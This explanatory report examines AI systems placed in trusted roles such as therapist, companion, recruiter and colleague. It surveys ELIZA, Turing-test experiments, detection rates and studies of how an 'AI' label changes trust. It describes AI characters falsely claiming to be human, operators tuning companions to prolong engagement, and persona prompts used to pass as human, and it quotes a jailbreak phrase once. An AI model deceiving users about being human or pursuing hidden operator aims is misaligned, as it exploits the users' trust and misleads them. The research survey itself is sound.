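# AI in trusted human roles: therapists, companions, artistic partners, recruiters and colleagues that people may not know are AI

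## What it means to accept an AI in a human role without knowing it

People have mistaken computer programs for other people since the 1960s, when the first programs that could hold a typed conversation appeared. In *A Turing Test Passed*, the computer scientist Daniel Bobrow described an early case at Bolt Beranek and Newman, a technology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. A vice president came to the computer room one Saturday morning, hoping to use the machine for a demonstration, and found a note asking him to type his messages into the teletype (an electric typewriter wired to the computer). He asked whether he could use the computer that morning, and the program replied by asking why he wanted to know. He believed he was corresponding with Bobrow.

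The vice president lost little more than a few minutes and perhaps his temper. But he had made his request politely and presumed that the program's odd answer had a reason behind it, because people owe that to a colleague. Conversational programs have since become much better, and people now meet them as therapists, companions, artistic partners, recruiters and colleagues. These people can be in several different situations that are easily confused. Some do not know that they are dealing with an AI, and some are dealing with a real person who is passing on an AI's words. Others know that it is an AI but lose sight of the fact, or remain aware of it but have no idea whom the AI works for.

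### What a role entitles its holder to

A *trusted role* is a social position whose holder people confide in, believe or obey because of the position. For example, a patient may tell a therapist in the first hour what she has never told her sister, before she has any evidence about this therapist in particular. People give the holder of a trusted role their confidences, belief (they take the holder's word without checking), time, obedience within limits, and access to things that outsiders cannot reach, such as files or unfinished work. How much of each they give depends on the role.

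| Role | What people grant the holder because of the role |
|---|---|
| Therapist | Confidences about illness, shame and fear; belief in the therapist's reading of them; obedience to advice between sessions |
| Companion (friend or romantic partner) | Confidences; time, at all hours; belief that the affection is real |
| Artistic partner | Access to unfinished work; time; belief in the partner's taste and candour |
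| Recruiter | Confidences about pay, career and personal details; obedience to instructions about forms, tests and interviews |
| Colleague | Access to systems, files and business secrets; belief in what he or she reports; obedience to ordinary requests |

People trust someone in these roles partly because they assume that person has something to lose. A therapist can lose a licence, a colleague a job, and a friend the friendship. An AI in the same role receives the same trust but has none of this to lose. If anyone is accountable for its conduct, it is the company or person who put it there, and the user may not know who that is. So an AI could do the job as well as a person and still leave the user without a protection she assumed she had.

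### Language models and agents

The AI in these roles is nearly always a *language model*, the kind of program behind current chatbots, which produces replies in ordinary language. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the conversation so far, the model computes a probability for each token that might follow. The system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Further training, on examples of good replies and on ratings, gets the model to answer questions and stay on the subject instead of only continuing the text.

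The operator (whoever offers the service) can give the model a trusted role before the user types anything, through written instructions that the user normally never sees. These instructions may include a name, a life story, a tone of voice and an aim. The same model can be a brisk recruiter called Tom in one window and a tender companion called Mia in the next.

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to memory and tools so that it can act over time as well as answer. A program runs the model in a loop. The model writes an action, such as sending an email or checking a calendar, and the program carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then writes the next action. Memory is commonly a store of notes that the program shows the model again when they are relevant to the conversation. To hold a role for long, a model needs memory, tools or both. For example, a companion has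 to remember the next day that the user's mother is ill, and a colleague has to be able to open files.

### Four kinds of not knowing

*Concealed AI* is an AI that someone believes is human because other people told them so or led them to think so. Deception here means causing someone to hold a false belief, either through what one says or through how one sets up the situation. The vice president met a concealed AI, and the note on the teletype was part of the setup that deceived him. He held the false belief whether or not anyone meant to trick him, though intent matters in deciding blame.

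In *hidden AI assistance*, a person holds the role but secretly takes their words or judgements from an AI, as some therapists have done with ChatGPT. The client is right that a human is listening to her, but she mistakes the AI's thoughts for the therapist's.

*Lapsed awareness* is the state of a user who has heard that the partner is an AI but responds, for a time, as if it were a person. She need not hold any explicit false belief. She still knows that the partner is an AI but does not have it in mind, much as a filmgoer knows that the man on the screen is an actor without thinking about it.

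A user faces a *hidden purpose* when she knows she is dealing with an AI but not what its operator has set it up to achieve, or for whom. The operator of a companion app may tune its characters to lengthen conversations, and an AI careers adviser may favour the vacancies of the firm that pays for it. Not knowing the purpose leaves her open to manipulation, which is influence that exploits a weakness in someone's deliberation instead of giving reasons they could assess. A hidden purpose is not in itself manipulation, since the purpose may be harmless.

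Asking a person mid-conversation who they are talking to separates most cases. Someone talking to a concealed AI says "a person" and is wrong. Someone talking to a human who has hidden AI assistance gives the same answer and is right, but is wrong about whose words they are. A user whose awareness has lapsed says "an AI", as does a user facing a hidden purpose, who doesn't know what the AI is for. The test is crude because the question itself restores lapsed awareness. The distinctions are still worth keeping, because being told "this is an AI" informs the first person, reminds the third and does not help the fourth. It is therefore better to use "hidden purpose" only when the person knows they are dealing with an AI. The victim of a fraud run through a concealed AI is also unaware of its purpose, but first needs to learn that it is an AI.

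### Hard cases

Suppose a job candidate receives an email signed "Laura Bennett, Talent Team". If software wrote and sent it, and Laura Bennett does not exist or never sees the exchange, the candidate is dealing with a concealed AI, because he thinks a person chose him and will read his reply. If software drafts the emails but she reads each one and sends it herself, this is hidden AI assistance. If her firm only inserts his name into a form letter she wrote, it is neither, even though the process is automated, because the words are hers and most people recognize a form letter. The email may look identical in all these cases, so the candidate cannot tell which one applies by reading it more carefully.

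A fourteen-year-old girl talks to a chatbot on her phone every evening. The app told her at the start that it was an AI, and she would say so if her mother asked, but she sometimes forgets, which makes this a case of lapsed awareness. If the app's maker has also tuned the character to keep her talking, and she does not know it, this is also a case of hidden purpose. Her lapsed awareness makes the hidden purpose worse, because a girl who treats the character as a friend is unlikely to wonder what it is for. If she asks the character whether it is real, and believes it when it replies that it is a girl in Ohio, she is dealing with a concealed AI, even though the app told her the truth on the first day.

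Someone who has a chatbot draft her consoling messages to a friend looks like she is hiding AI assistance, but it is hard to say how much help counts as deception, since nobody feels deceived by a spelling checker. A reasonable test is whether the AI supplied what the recipient values the role for. Her friend wants, roughly, for her to have thought about him and found something to say, so it matters if the chatbot supplied the thought, but not if it only corrected her punctuation. If she mentions that she had help, nothing is hidden any longer. If she lets an agent answer on its own and stops reading the exchange, no person holds the role, and her friend is dealing with a concealed AI under her real name. She too may not know what she is dealing with, if the chatbot's operator has given it aims that she is unaware of.

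The fictional doctor is the hardest case to classify under the four kinds. A companion app offers a character who introduces himself as a physician, with a notice under the chat window that everything he says is fiction (a case in Pennsylvania concerns a character of this sort). A user who reads the notice and plays along fits none of the four kinds. A user who forgets it for a while shows lapsed awareness, and one who believes the character's claim to be a human doctor faces a concealed AI despite the notice. Another user may know throughout that the doctor is an AI but assume that qualified doctors have checked its advice. Her mistake is about the AI's competence, so none of the four kinds covers it. It could easily be the most harmful of these mistakes, because people tend to believe someone with the title of doctor.

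### ELIZA

The oldest evidence on lapsed awareness comes from an earlier version of the program that answered the vice president. Joseph Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) described the program, which he wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study conversation between people and machines. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a distant computer, which typed a sentence back. The program had almost no information about the world, only rules for taking sentences apart and putting them together again. To explain these rules, Weizenbaum imagined a foreigner with little English and a good ear who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to seem sympathetic, the foreigner replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

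ELIZA did the same in a fixed series of steps. It scanned the sentence for ranked keywords and kept the highest-ranked one. As it scanned, it swapped pronouns where the rules required it, so that "my" became "your". It then tried the keyword's patterns in turn until one fitted. For example, the pattern "any words, *you*, any words, *me*" splits the sentence "It seems that you hate me" into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The pattern's reassembly rule drops the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase, which produces "What makes you think I hate you".

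A few refinements made the replies less mechanical. The program ranked keywords, so in "I know everybody laughed at me" it could respond to "everybody" rather than "I" and ask whom in particular the user was thinking of. When the same pattern came up again, it used the next reassembly rule in its list to avoid repeating itself too soon. When it found no keyword, it typed something like "Please go on" or returned to an earlier remark containing the word "my", a few of which it stored for this purpose. The largest dictionary that Weizenbaum had tried by 1966 held about fifty keywords.

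ELIZA's rules were kept in a separate file called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely hands the patient's statements back as questions. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can plausibly appear ignorant. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", she assumes he has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that the patient supplies this assumption herself, and that it sustains her sense of being heard and understood.

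A year later, Weizenbaum (1967) reported the best-known observation in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and, he wrote, "of course, she knew she was talking to a machine". Because she knew this, it was not a case of concealed AI. One day she asked to try the program, and after a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum took this as testimony to the illusion of understanding that the program maintained.

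The anecdote supports less than people have since claimed. She may have wanted privacy from her employer, who was standing there reading, just as people hide a diary without thinking it is a person. If Weizenbaum remembered it correctly, the anecdote does show that someone who knew she was using a program began within minutes to type things she wanted no one to see. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to pretend they were really talking to one, so some users who seemed to forget it was a program were probably pretending, as he had asked. He later made a broader claim in a passage from his 1976 book that Berry and Ciston (2024) reproduce. He recalled how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program and wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", but he did not say how many people this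 affected.

Berry and Ciston compared the surviving versions of the famous printed dialogue, in which a young woman complains about her boyfriend, and found that her lines differ between them. In an archive copy from March 1965, she hopes to get along with her father, while in the published text it is her mother. They suspect that Weizenbaum assembled the dialogue from several conversations, and they warn against identifying the young woman with the secretary, as later writers have often done. The program's lines are better verified. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, running again with the 1966 script, reproduced the published dialogue except in two places.

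Weizenbaum wrote in his 1966 paper that some subjects had been very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. These people believed they were talking to a person and held on to that belief when told otherwise, so not all of ELIZA's users knew it was a program and merely forgot. He also sketched experiments with deliberate concealment, in which subjects would find it credible that a human being sat at a similar typewriter in another room, but he did not carry them out. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that such experiments were ELIZA's purpose, and that Weizenbaum meant to build a platform for studying how people interpret machines, not a chatbot.

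The term *ELIZA effect* came later. Douglas Hofstadter, whom Berry and Ciston quote, used it for people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer strings together. This is close to lapsed awareness but distinct from it. A user can overrate a program's understanding while fully aware that it is a program, and can respond to it as if it were a person without having any opinion about its understanding. The distinction matters more now because people disagree about how much understanding can properly be attributed to a current language model, which was never in dispute for a program with fifty keywords and a list of patterns. Whether a user has momentarily stopped treating her partner as an AI does not depend on how that dispute is resolved.

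Shrager holds that the illusion comes from interpretation, the normal and continuous process of assigning meaning to what one encounters. On this account it requires no abnormal error, let alone the delusion Weizenbaum described. Shrager cites the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who studied ELIZA in the late 1960s and was interested in how the machine exploited the requirements of ordinary conversation. People had to work to make sense of its turns, and that work gave them the feeling of a real exchange. If this is right, competent speakers can be expected to lose awareness that their partner is a machine, and telling them once will not prevent it. Better replies would leave them less of this work to do. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, traces a line from ELIZA to ChatGPT and thinks the ability to create personas probably led OpenAI to choose the chat format in 2022, though he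 notes that the company has never fully explained the choice.

The same sort of program could also deceive people outright if set up differently. In 1989 Humphrys, then a student in Dublin, connected an ELIZA-type program to his network account to answer messages while he was away. One evening in May, a stranger at Drake University in Iowa chatted with it from 8.12 until 9.39, Irish time, without knowing it was a program.

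Whether these people were deceived is a separate question from whether they welcomed what they met. The secretary was not deceived, and she wanted to continue the conversation in private. The vice president was deceived and did not get to use his computer. Humphrys's stranger was deceived and stayed for nearly an hour and a half, so something held his attention, though he may not have enjoyed it. A job applicant who meets an openly labelled AI interviewer but would much rather have had a person is neither deceived nor pleased. A user's satisfaction is therefore no evidence that she knew what she was talking to, and proof that she was deceived does not show that she would have refused had she known. Finding that out requires telling her and seeing whether she continues the conversation.

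## Whether people can tell an AI from a person

Clients would not need to be told they were talking to an AI if they could recognize one themselves. Researchers usually study this ability with the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as a practical substitute for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two unseen witnesses, a person and a machine. Both try to convince the interrogator that they are human, and the interrogator then has to choose which one is. The machine passes if interrogators choose no better than chance.

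Many experiments use a simpler two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one partner and decides whether it is a person. The three-party version gives her more help, because she can compare the machine with a person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. A patient or a job applicant has neither advantage. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million players had anonymous two-minute chats, each with one partner. They were right 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot.

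### The three-party test with models of 2025

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the harder, three-party version on models that were current in early 2025. They released their main results that March. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator typed to both witnesses on a split screen for up to five minutes, and the median round had eight messages.

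Jones and Bergen gave the language models either a short or a long prompt. In the short one, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included the rules of the game and some recent news. In the long one, they also asked it to play a young introvert who knew internet culture and used slang. They tested ELIZA, Weizenbaum's 1960s program, as well, to check that the interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. The table shows the share of games in which interrogators took the AI for the human.

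| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short instruction | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, short instruction | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, short instruction | 17% | 25% | 21% |

A figure near 50% means that interrogators could not tell the two apart. With GPT-4.5 in character, they did worse than chance, picking it over a real person in nearly three games out of four. Interrogators can only compare each witness with their own idea of how people and AIs behave, and the persona instruction steered the model towards their idea of a person. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they had also been told to play a nineteen-year-old who uses slang. The undergraduates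 did somewhat better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they knew the same campus gossip and lunch spots as the human witnesses, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over their fellow students most of the time.

When the same models had no instructions to play a character, judges picked them as the human less than half the time, so people can fairly easily identify an undisguised chatbot when comparing it with a human. This is little reassurance about concealed AI, because anyone hiding an AI can add a paragraph of instructions giving it a character.

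Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. In 19%, they asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had expected to matter.

### Longer conversations, another language and voice

Interrogators still often mistook an AI for a person when they had fifteen minutes to talk instead of five. Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 Prolific workers and fifteen-minute games, which had a median of 22 messages each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 with the same character. Interrogators took it for the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), an experiment in which readers tried to tell real online group discussions from simulated ones, also found no significant effect of length.

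The most recent test comes from Finland. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected Finnish judges to do better than American ones, because models have seen much less Finnish text and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the written language. In May 2026 they had 36 people question a hidden human and ChatGPT 5.2, which answered under a role description it had drafted itself. The model also received the length of the human's answer and had to match it, so judges could not use length as a clue. The games took between 30 and 100 minutes but averaged only about five questions. At the end 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. The sample is too small to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference, but the results show no sign of the predicted advantage.

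In speech, people could usually tell the AI systems of 2025 from humans. For *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine systems that listen and reply aloud, and played the recordings to 397 listeners. The listeners judged the machines to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system, and judged real speakers to be human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The content of the machines' replies rarely gave them away, since it scored close to human levels for logic and memory. But the machines spoke with a regular rhythm, put stress in the wrong places and seldom said "um" or took an audible breath. The listeners heard clips of about a minute or less and could not ask questions, and voice systems have had a year to improve since. The results also don't cover deepfakes, which imitate a particular person's voice or face and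 are a danger mainly with supposed recruiters and colleagues.

None of these tests lasted nearly as long as a friendship or a course of therapy. In *Identity from the Outside*, a review of the evidence on AI copies of people, Brunet (2026) found no study in which judges interacted with a copy for weeks or months to see when they would recognize it as one. A seven-day study of companionship over WhatsApp comes closer to the pace of a real acquaintance. Over a longer period, an AI might contradict itself or forget what a friend would remember, but it would also have time to earn enough trust that people stop checking whether it is human.

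### Therapists' replies

Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, tested whether people could tell ChatGPT's replies from those of therapists. They wrote 18 vignettes, short scenes from couple therapy. In a similar sample scene, a woman who has been feeling low tells her partner that she feels misunderstood when she is told to "snap out of it". Thirteen professionals, most of them clinical psychologists, each wrote replies to nine vignettes, knowing that they were competing with ChatGPT. The professionals then voted for the colleagues' replies they thought most likely to win, and the researchers picked ChatGPT's best replies. In March 2024, 830 participants in the United States read one reply to each vignette, either the professionals' chosen reply or ChatGPT's, selected at random, and guessed who had written it.

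Readers recognised a therapist's reply as a therapist's 56.1% of the time and ChatGPT's as ChatGPT's 51.2% of the time. Depending on the vignette, the share who recognised the therapist ranged from 33% to 78%, and the share who recognised ChatGPT ranged from 34% to 75%. If readers had been guessing, every vignette would have come out near 50%. They seem instead to have shared some ideas about how a therapist writes, which led them to the right answer on some replies and the wrong one on others.

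The experiment shows that people can hardly tell whether a therapist or an AI wrote a single paragraph of advice. It did not test whether a client would notice over months of sessions, in which a therapist has to respond to what the client says and remember earlier conversations.

### What a verdict of "AI" is worth

Suppose a client reads a message from her online therapist and decides that an AI wrote it. How much she should trust her judgment depends on both her skill and how common AI-written replies are. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, combines these two factors. Suppose that, of 1,000 replies, an AI wrote 100 and therapists wrote 900, and that she is as good a judge as the participants in the study by Hatch and colleagues.

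1. She recognises 51.2% of the AI replies, which is about 51 of the 100.
2. She recognises 56.1% of the therapists' replies and therefore mistakes the other 43.9% for AI, which is about 395 of the 900.
3. She says "AI" about 446 times in all, and is right in 51 of them.

Written as a formula:

P(AI, given the verdict "AI") = (0.10 × 0.512) / (0.10 × 0.512 + 0.90 × 0.439) = 0.0512 / 0.4463 ≈ 11.5%

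Before she read the message, the probability that an AI wrote it was 10%. Deciding that an AI wrote it raises the probability to 11.5%, and deciding that a human wrote it would have lowered it only to 8.8%, so she learns almost nothing either way.

If the client uses a detector that correctly classifies 90% of both AI and human replies, it will flag 90 of the 100 AI replies, but also 90 of the 900 human ones. The chance that a flagged reply came from an AI is therefore (0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%. A client who confronted her therapist because of a flag would be accusing an honest one half the time. This result depends on the assumption that AI wrote 10% of replies. If AI wrote half of all replies, the detector would be right 90% of the time and the client's own judgment 54%.

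### What people go by

In Jones and Bergen's experiments, interrogators cited linguistic style as a reason for 27% of their verdicts, more than any other clue. Style helps only to the extent that people and AIs write differently, and an AI's operator can change how it writes. In the Finnish test, the model's instructions were to use unfinished sentences, small hesitations and everyday expressions. Participants mentioned colloquial language in 23 judgements, always as a sign of the human. They were right twice, wrong fifteen times and undecided in the rest. Segersven and Henttonen point out that style had always been the best clue in earlier experiments, where the impostor was a human outsider trying to pass as a member of a group. Unlike such outsiders, the model did not get the slang wrong.

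Speed is even easier to disguise. A person cannot type three careful paragraphs in two seconds, but a program can delay its reply to match human typing speed. Jones and Bergen delayed each AI message according to its length and the length of the message before it.

A witness who did not know something was more likely to be the human, the reverse of what Turing had in mind, and verdicts based on such ignorance were among the most accurate. This clue will probably stop working too, because an operator can tell a model to feign ignorance. The Finnish role description allowed the model to forget details, dodge questions and be unsure. Questions about recent news used to expose models whose training had ended months earlier, but Jones and Bergen put the news in the instructions.

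People also expect humans to be warm and machines to be bland or polite, so they mistake some machines for people and some people for machines. Some interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it seemed sarcastic or because, as one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". In the study by Hatch and colleagues, participants rated each reply for understanding, care and similar qualities on a scale that ran up to 35. Replies they attributed to a therapist averaged 29.5 and those they attributed to ChatGPT averaged 23.8, although ChatGPT's replies actually scored slightly higher overall (27.7 against 26.1). Believing that ChatGPT had written a reply may have lowered their rating of it. Equally, they may have assumed that kind replies came from a person, which would have helped ChatGPT pass as a therapist because its replies were usually kinder. The experiment cannot separate these explanations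 because participants decided for themselves who had written each reply.

Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model drop its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). Few of them tried either, and those who did may have been more skilful interrogators anyway. Such probing is also socially risky in ordinary life. An applicant who types gibberish to a recruiter may lose the job if the recruiter is a person.

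### Experienced readers

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) provide the best evidence that people can learn to detect AI text. They paid nine native English speakers to judge articles of up to 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by a language model given the same headlines. The four who did not use language models, or did not use them for writing, flagged 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones. This is close to guessing, yet they were confident in their answers. The other five, who often wrote or edited with language models, caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% to 4% of the human ones. If one article in ten came from an AI, a verdict of "AI" from one of these five would be right about three times in four.

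Nobody had trained the five or told them which answers were right. They had learned to recognise the models' habits through their work, such as overused words and vaguely hopeful endings. The inexperienced readers took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and good grammar as a sign of a human, although people make more grammatical mistakes than models do. But skill with one model does not always carry over to another. One of the five, who had never used Claude, caught only 80% of the articles by that model and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones. Another relied on signs of informality and caught only 17% of articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers instructed it to write more like a human. A majority vote of the five was wrong about only one article in 300, but few people can have five editors check their messages.

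It is less clear that experience helps in conversation. In Li and colleagues' study, the listeners who knew AI best were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those who knew it least. But Jones and Bergen found no link in any of their experiments between accuracy and knowledge of language models or frequent use of chatbots. Their result is compatible with the finding on articles, because an article is long enough for the model's habits to show, while a chat message in the Turing test could have at most 300 characters and came from a model instructed to write like a teenager. Using chatbots often also differs from editing their prose for a living. Judging a finished article, poem or song may well be a different skill from recognizing an AI in conversation.

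### Suspecting without being asked

Everyone in these experiments knew that an AI might be present and was looking for it, unlike most people who open a message from a recruiter or a friend. In 2025 ELIZA fooled interrogators in fewer than a quarter of games, yet a program of the same type fooled Humphrys's stranger, who had no reason to wonder what he was talking to.

In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) measured this difference in an experiment with 647 Americans. Participants imagined receiving an email, in a personal or professional setting, and gave their impression of the sender. The researchers told one group that the sender had written the email alone, a second that an AI had generated it, and a third only that the sender might have used AI. They told the fourth group nothing about AI.

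The fourth group, whose members were in the position of an ordinary reader, formed practically the same impressions of the sender as people who knew that the sender had written every word. Those who knew that an AI had generated the email thought much less of the sender, so a reader who is unsure should form an impression somewhere in between, or about halfway if she thinks AI use is as likely as not. The fourth group instead behaved as if the chance of AI were close to zero, although 46% of all the participants admitted to having used such tools for their own messages in the previous two weeks. Even the third group, whom the researchers had reminded of the possibility, judged the sender more favourably than Zhu and Molnar thought warranted.

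Zhu and Molnar's experiment used imaginary emails and concerned only hidden AI assistance, so it did not test whether people suspect that no person is there at all. But a reader who doesn't suspect that a friend had AI help with an email seems unlikely to wonder whether the friend exists.

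## What people do differently when they believe the partner is human

People react both to the words of a message and to their belief about who wrote it. Hatch and colleagues could not separate these two effects in their study because readers guessed the author for themselves. To separate them, researchers have to randomly assign both the text each participant reads and what they tell the participant about its author.

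### Separating the author from the label

The usual way to do this is a two-by-two design, with four groups of participants. Two groups read text by an AI and two read text by a person. Within each pair, the researchers tell one group that the author is human and the other that it is an AI, so half of the participants hear something false. The *label effect* is the difference in people's response to the same words depending on whether they hear that a human or an AI wrote them. To calculate it, researchers average over the two kinds of text:

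label effect = ½ × [(AI text, human label − AI text, AI label) + (human text, human label − human text, AI label)]

The source effect is calculated the same way, with text and label exchanged. If the label matters more for one kind of text than for the other, the two differences inside the brackets are unequal. Statisticians call this an interaction.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* used this design with answers to medical questions on an online forum. Readers rated ChatGPT's answers as more empathic than physicians' answers, regardless of who they believed had written them. They also rated answers as more empathic when they believed a physician had written them. Both effects were large, and they did not interact. Readers gave the highest ratings to ChatGPT's answers attributed to a physician, which is the combination people encounter when an AI is presented as human.

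*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which participants wrote about a difficult situation of their own and received a reply. Like bystanders reading a forum, they rated AI-written replies higher, but rated replies lower when they were labelled as AI. When the labels were truthful, the two effects cancelled out and participants felt equally heard by AI and humans, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). In another experiment that Wenger and colleagues describe, an AI wrote every reply and only the label varied. Participants again found replies labelled as human more empathetic, but less so the more they suspected that the supposed author had edited the reply with AI. Suspicion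 of hidden AI assistance therefore seems to have some of the same effect as an AI label.

### Closeness after fifteen minutes

All of these participants judged a single reply. The best evidence on the start of a relationship comes from *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), which reports two linked experiments with 492 students in Germany. The experiments used a text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, a fifteen-minute exercise in which two strangers take turns answering the same increasingly personal questions. Each participant answered three warm-up questions about name, home and studies, then eight more that were either small talk or "deep talk", such as what one's most treasured memory is.

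Kleinert and colleagues collected the partners' answers beforehand, so participants never interacted with a live partner. The answers for the six human partners came from students in a laboratory. For the six AI partners, the researchers used a one-sentence prompt asking PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six typical students and answer for them. To make the exchange seem live, they kept participants in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds and added random delays before some of the answers. Before and after the main questions, participants showed how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two overlapping circles, numbered from 1 (hardly any overlap) to 9 (the most overlap).

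In the first experiment, the researchers told all 322 participants that their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the AI's answers felt closer to their partner than those who had read a real student's (4.48 versus 3.85), a gap of about a third of a standard deviation. After small talk, those who had read the human answers felt closer (4.33 versus 3.82), though chance could explain that difference. Kleinert and colleagues had instead predicted that humans' advantage would be greatest in emotional conversation.

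The second experiment used only deep talk and added the partner's label as a variable. It compared the 164 deep-talk participants from the first experiment with 170 new ones, who were told that their partner was an AI. Kleinert and colleagues published the averages for each label and each kind of author, which imply that the two missing cells of the table are each about 3.7.

| Closeness after deep talk | Told that the partner was human | Told that the partner was an AI |
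|---|---|---|
| Answers by the AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Answers by people | 3.85 | about 3.7 |

Participants whose partner was labelled human rated their closeness 0.45 points higher than those whose partner was labelled AI (4.17 against 3.72), a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The label explained about 1.5% of the variation in closeness, so it would barely help predict how close any one participant felt. Closeness rose over the eight questions in both groups, by 1.21 points with a "human" partner and 1.03 with an "AI" one. More than half of the final gap therefore existed before the main questions began, so the AI label seems to have lowered initial closeness more than it slowed the rise.

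According to the paper's full title, the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The table fits this, with the AI leading by 0.63 under the human label and by almost nothing under the AI label. But the test for an interaction was not significant. If the label mattered equally for both kinds of text, a pattern at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that an AI label lowers closeness than that it cancels the AI's advantage.

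The study's design limits how widely its results apply. PaLM 2 was already old when the paper appeared, and a current model would probably do better. The participants were heterosexual students aged 18 to 35 without mental health problems, each paired with a partner of the same gender, so the results may not hold for a lonely widower or a patient in distress. The answers were scripted, so partners could not respond to what participants revealed, as friends often do. The human partners had also written their answers for someone in the same room, and embarrassment may have made them more guarded. The answers PaLM 2 wrote for an invented student were not subject to that embarrassment.

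### What people reveal

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's success in deep talk to *self-disclosure*, or telling another person private facts or feelings about oneself. They propose that the AI's characters disclosed more, that participants disclosed more in return, and that this exchange brought them closer. To test this, they used a program that measures what share of the words written are about oneself, emotions and social life.

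1. The AI's answers scored 38.0 on this measure and the human answers 32.3, a very large difference.
2. Participants who read the AI's answers scored slightly higher in their own replies, 34.8 against 33.3, a difference that only just reached significance (p = 0.049).
3. Participants felt closer to partners who disclosed more. The correlation was 0.24, so the partner's disclosure accounted for about 6% of the variation in closeness.
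4. Participants who disclosed more themselves did not feel significantly closer (a correlation of 0.12), although the paper's discussion states that they did.

There is therefore some evidence that the partner's disclosure increased closeness, but not that it did so by leading participants to disclose more themselves. The analysis is also exploratory. Kleinert and colleagues had registered their predictions about closeness in advance, but they turned to the word counts afterwards to explain an unexpected result. They also did not randomly assign partners to disclose more or less, so another difference in the AI's answers, such as warmth or polish, could have produced the same correlation. Word counts are also a rough measure of how much someone discloses. For example, "I love my family and my friends" scores high but reveals nothing, while "the test came back positive" scores close to zero.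 A better test would have one model play the same characters twice, once open and once reserved.

Participants scored 34.1 on this measure whether they believed they were writing to a person or to an AI. But they wrote more when they believed the partner was human, averaging 198 words compared with 182 for an AI. Kleinert and colleagues interpreted the shorter replies as a sign of lower motivation. People who wrote more also felt closer, but the experiment does not show which led to the other.

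Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues found a similar difference in *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (reported by Dolan, 2025, in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*). Their 22 participants each had two conversations with the same chatbot, using the same script, about matters such as health, work and personal goals. The researchers introduced it once as "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", a human research assistant. People wrote more to Sam, felt they had disclosed more and found the conversation more comforting. They rated D12 as slightly friendlier, expressed more emotion to it, and trusted the two about equally.

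Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. Laban concludes that the introduction itself made the difference, whether or not people believed it. That would resemble lapsed awareness. But each participant met both partners and could easily see that one had a name and the other a serial number, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and acted accordingly. With 22 people, the result is mainly a reason to run a larger experiment.

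Both studies found that people wrote longer replies when they believed their partner was human, but neither established that they shared more dangerous secrets. Ovsyannikova and colleagues cite evidence that people may tell a machine more because they do not expect it to judge them. If so, the label's effect could depend on what people are confiding. A man might chat longer with a person about his job but find it easier to tell a machine about his debts.

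### When the label makes little difference

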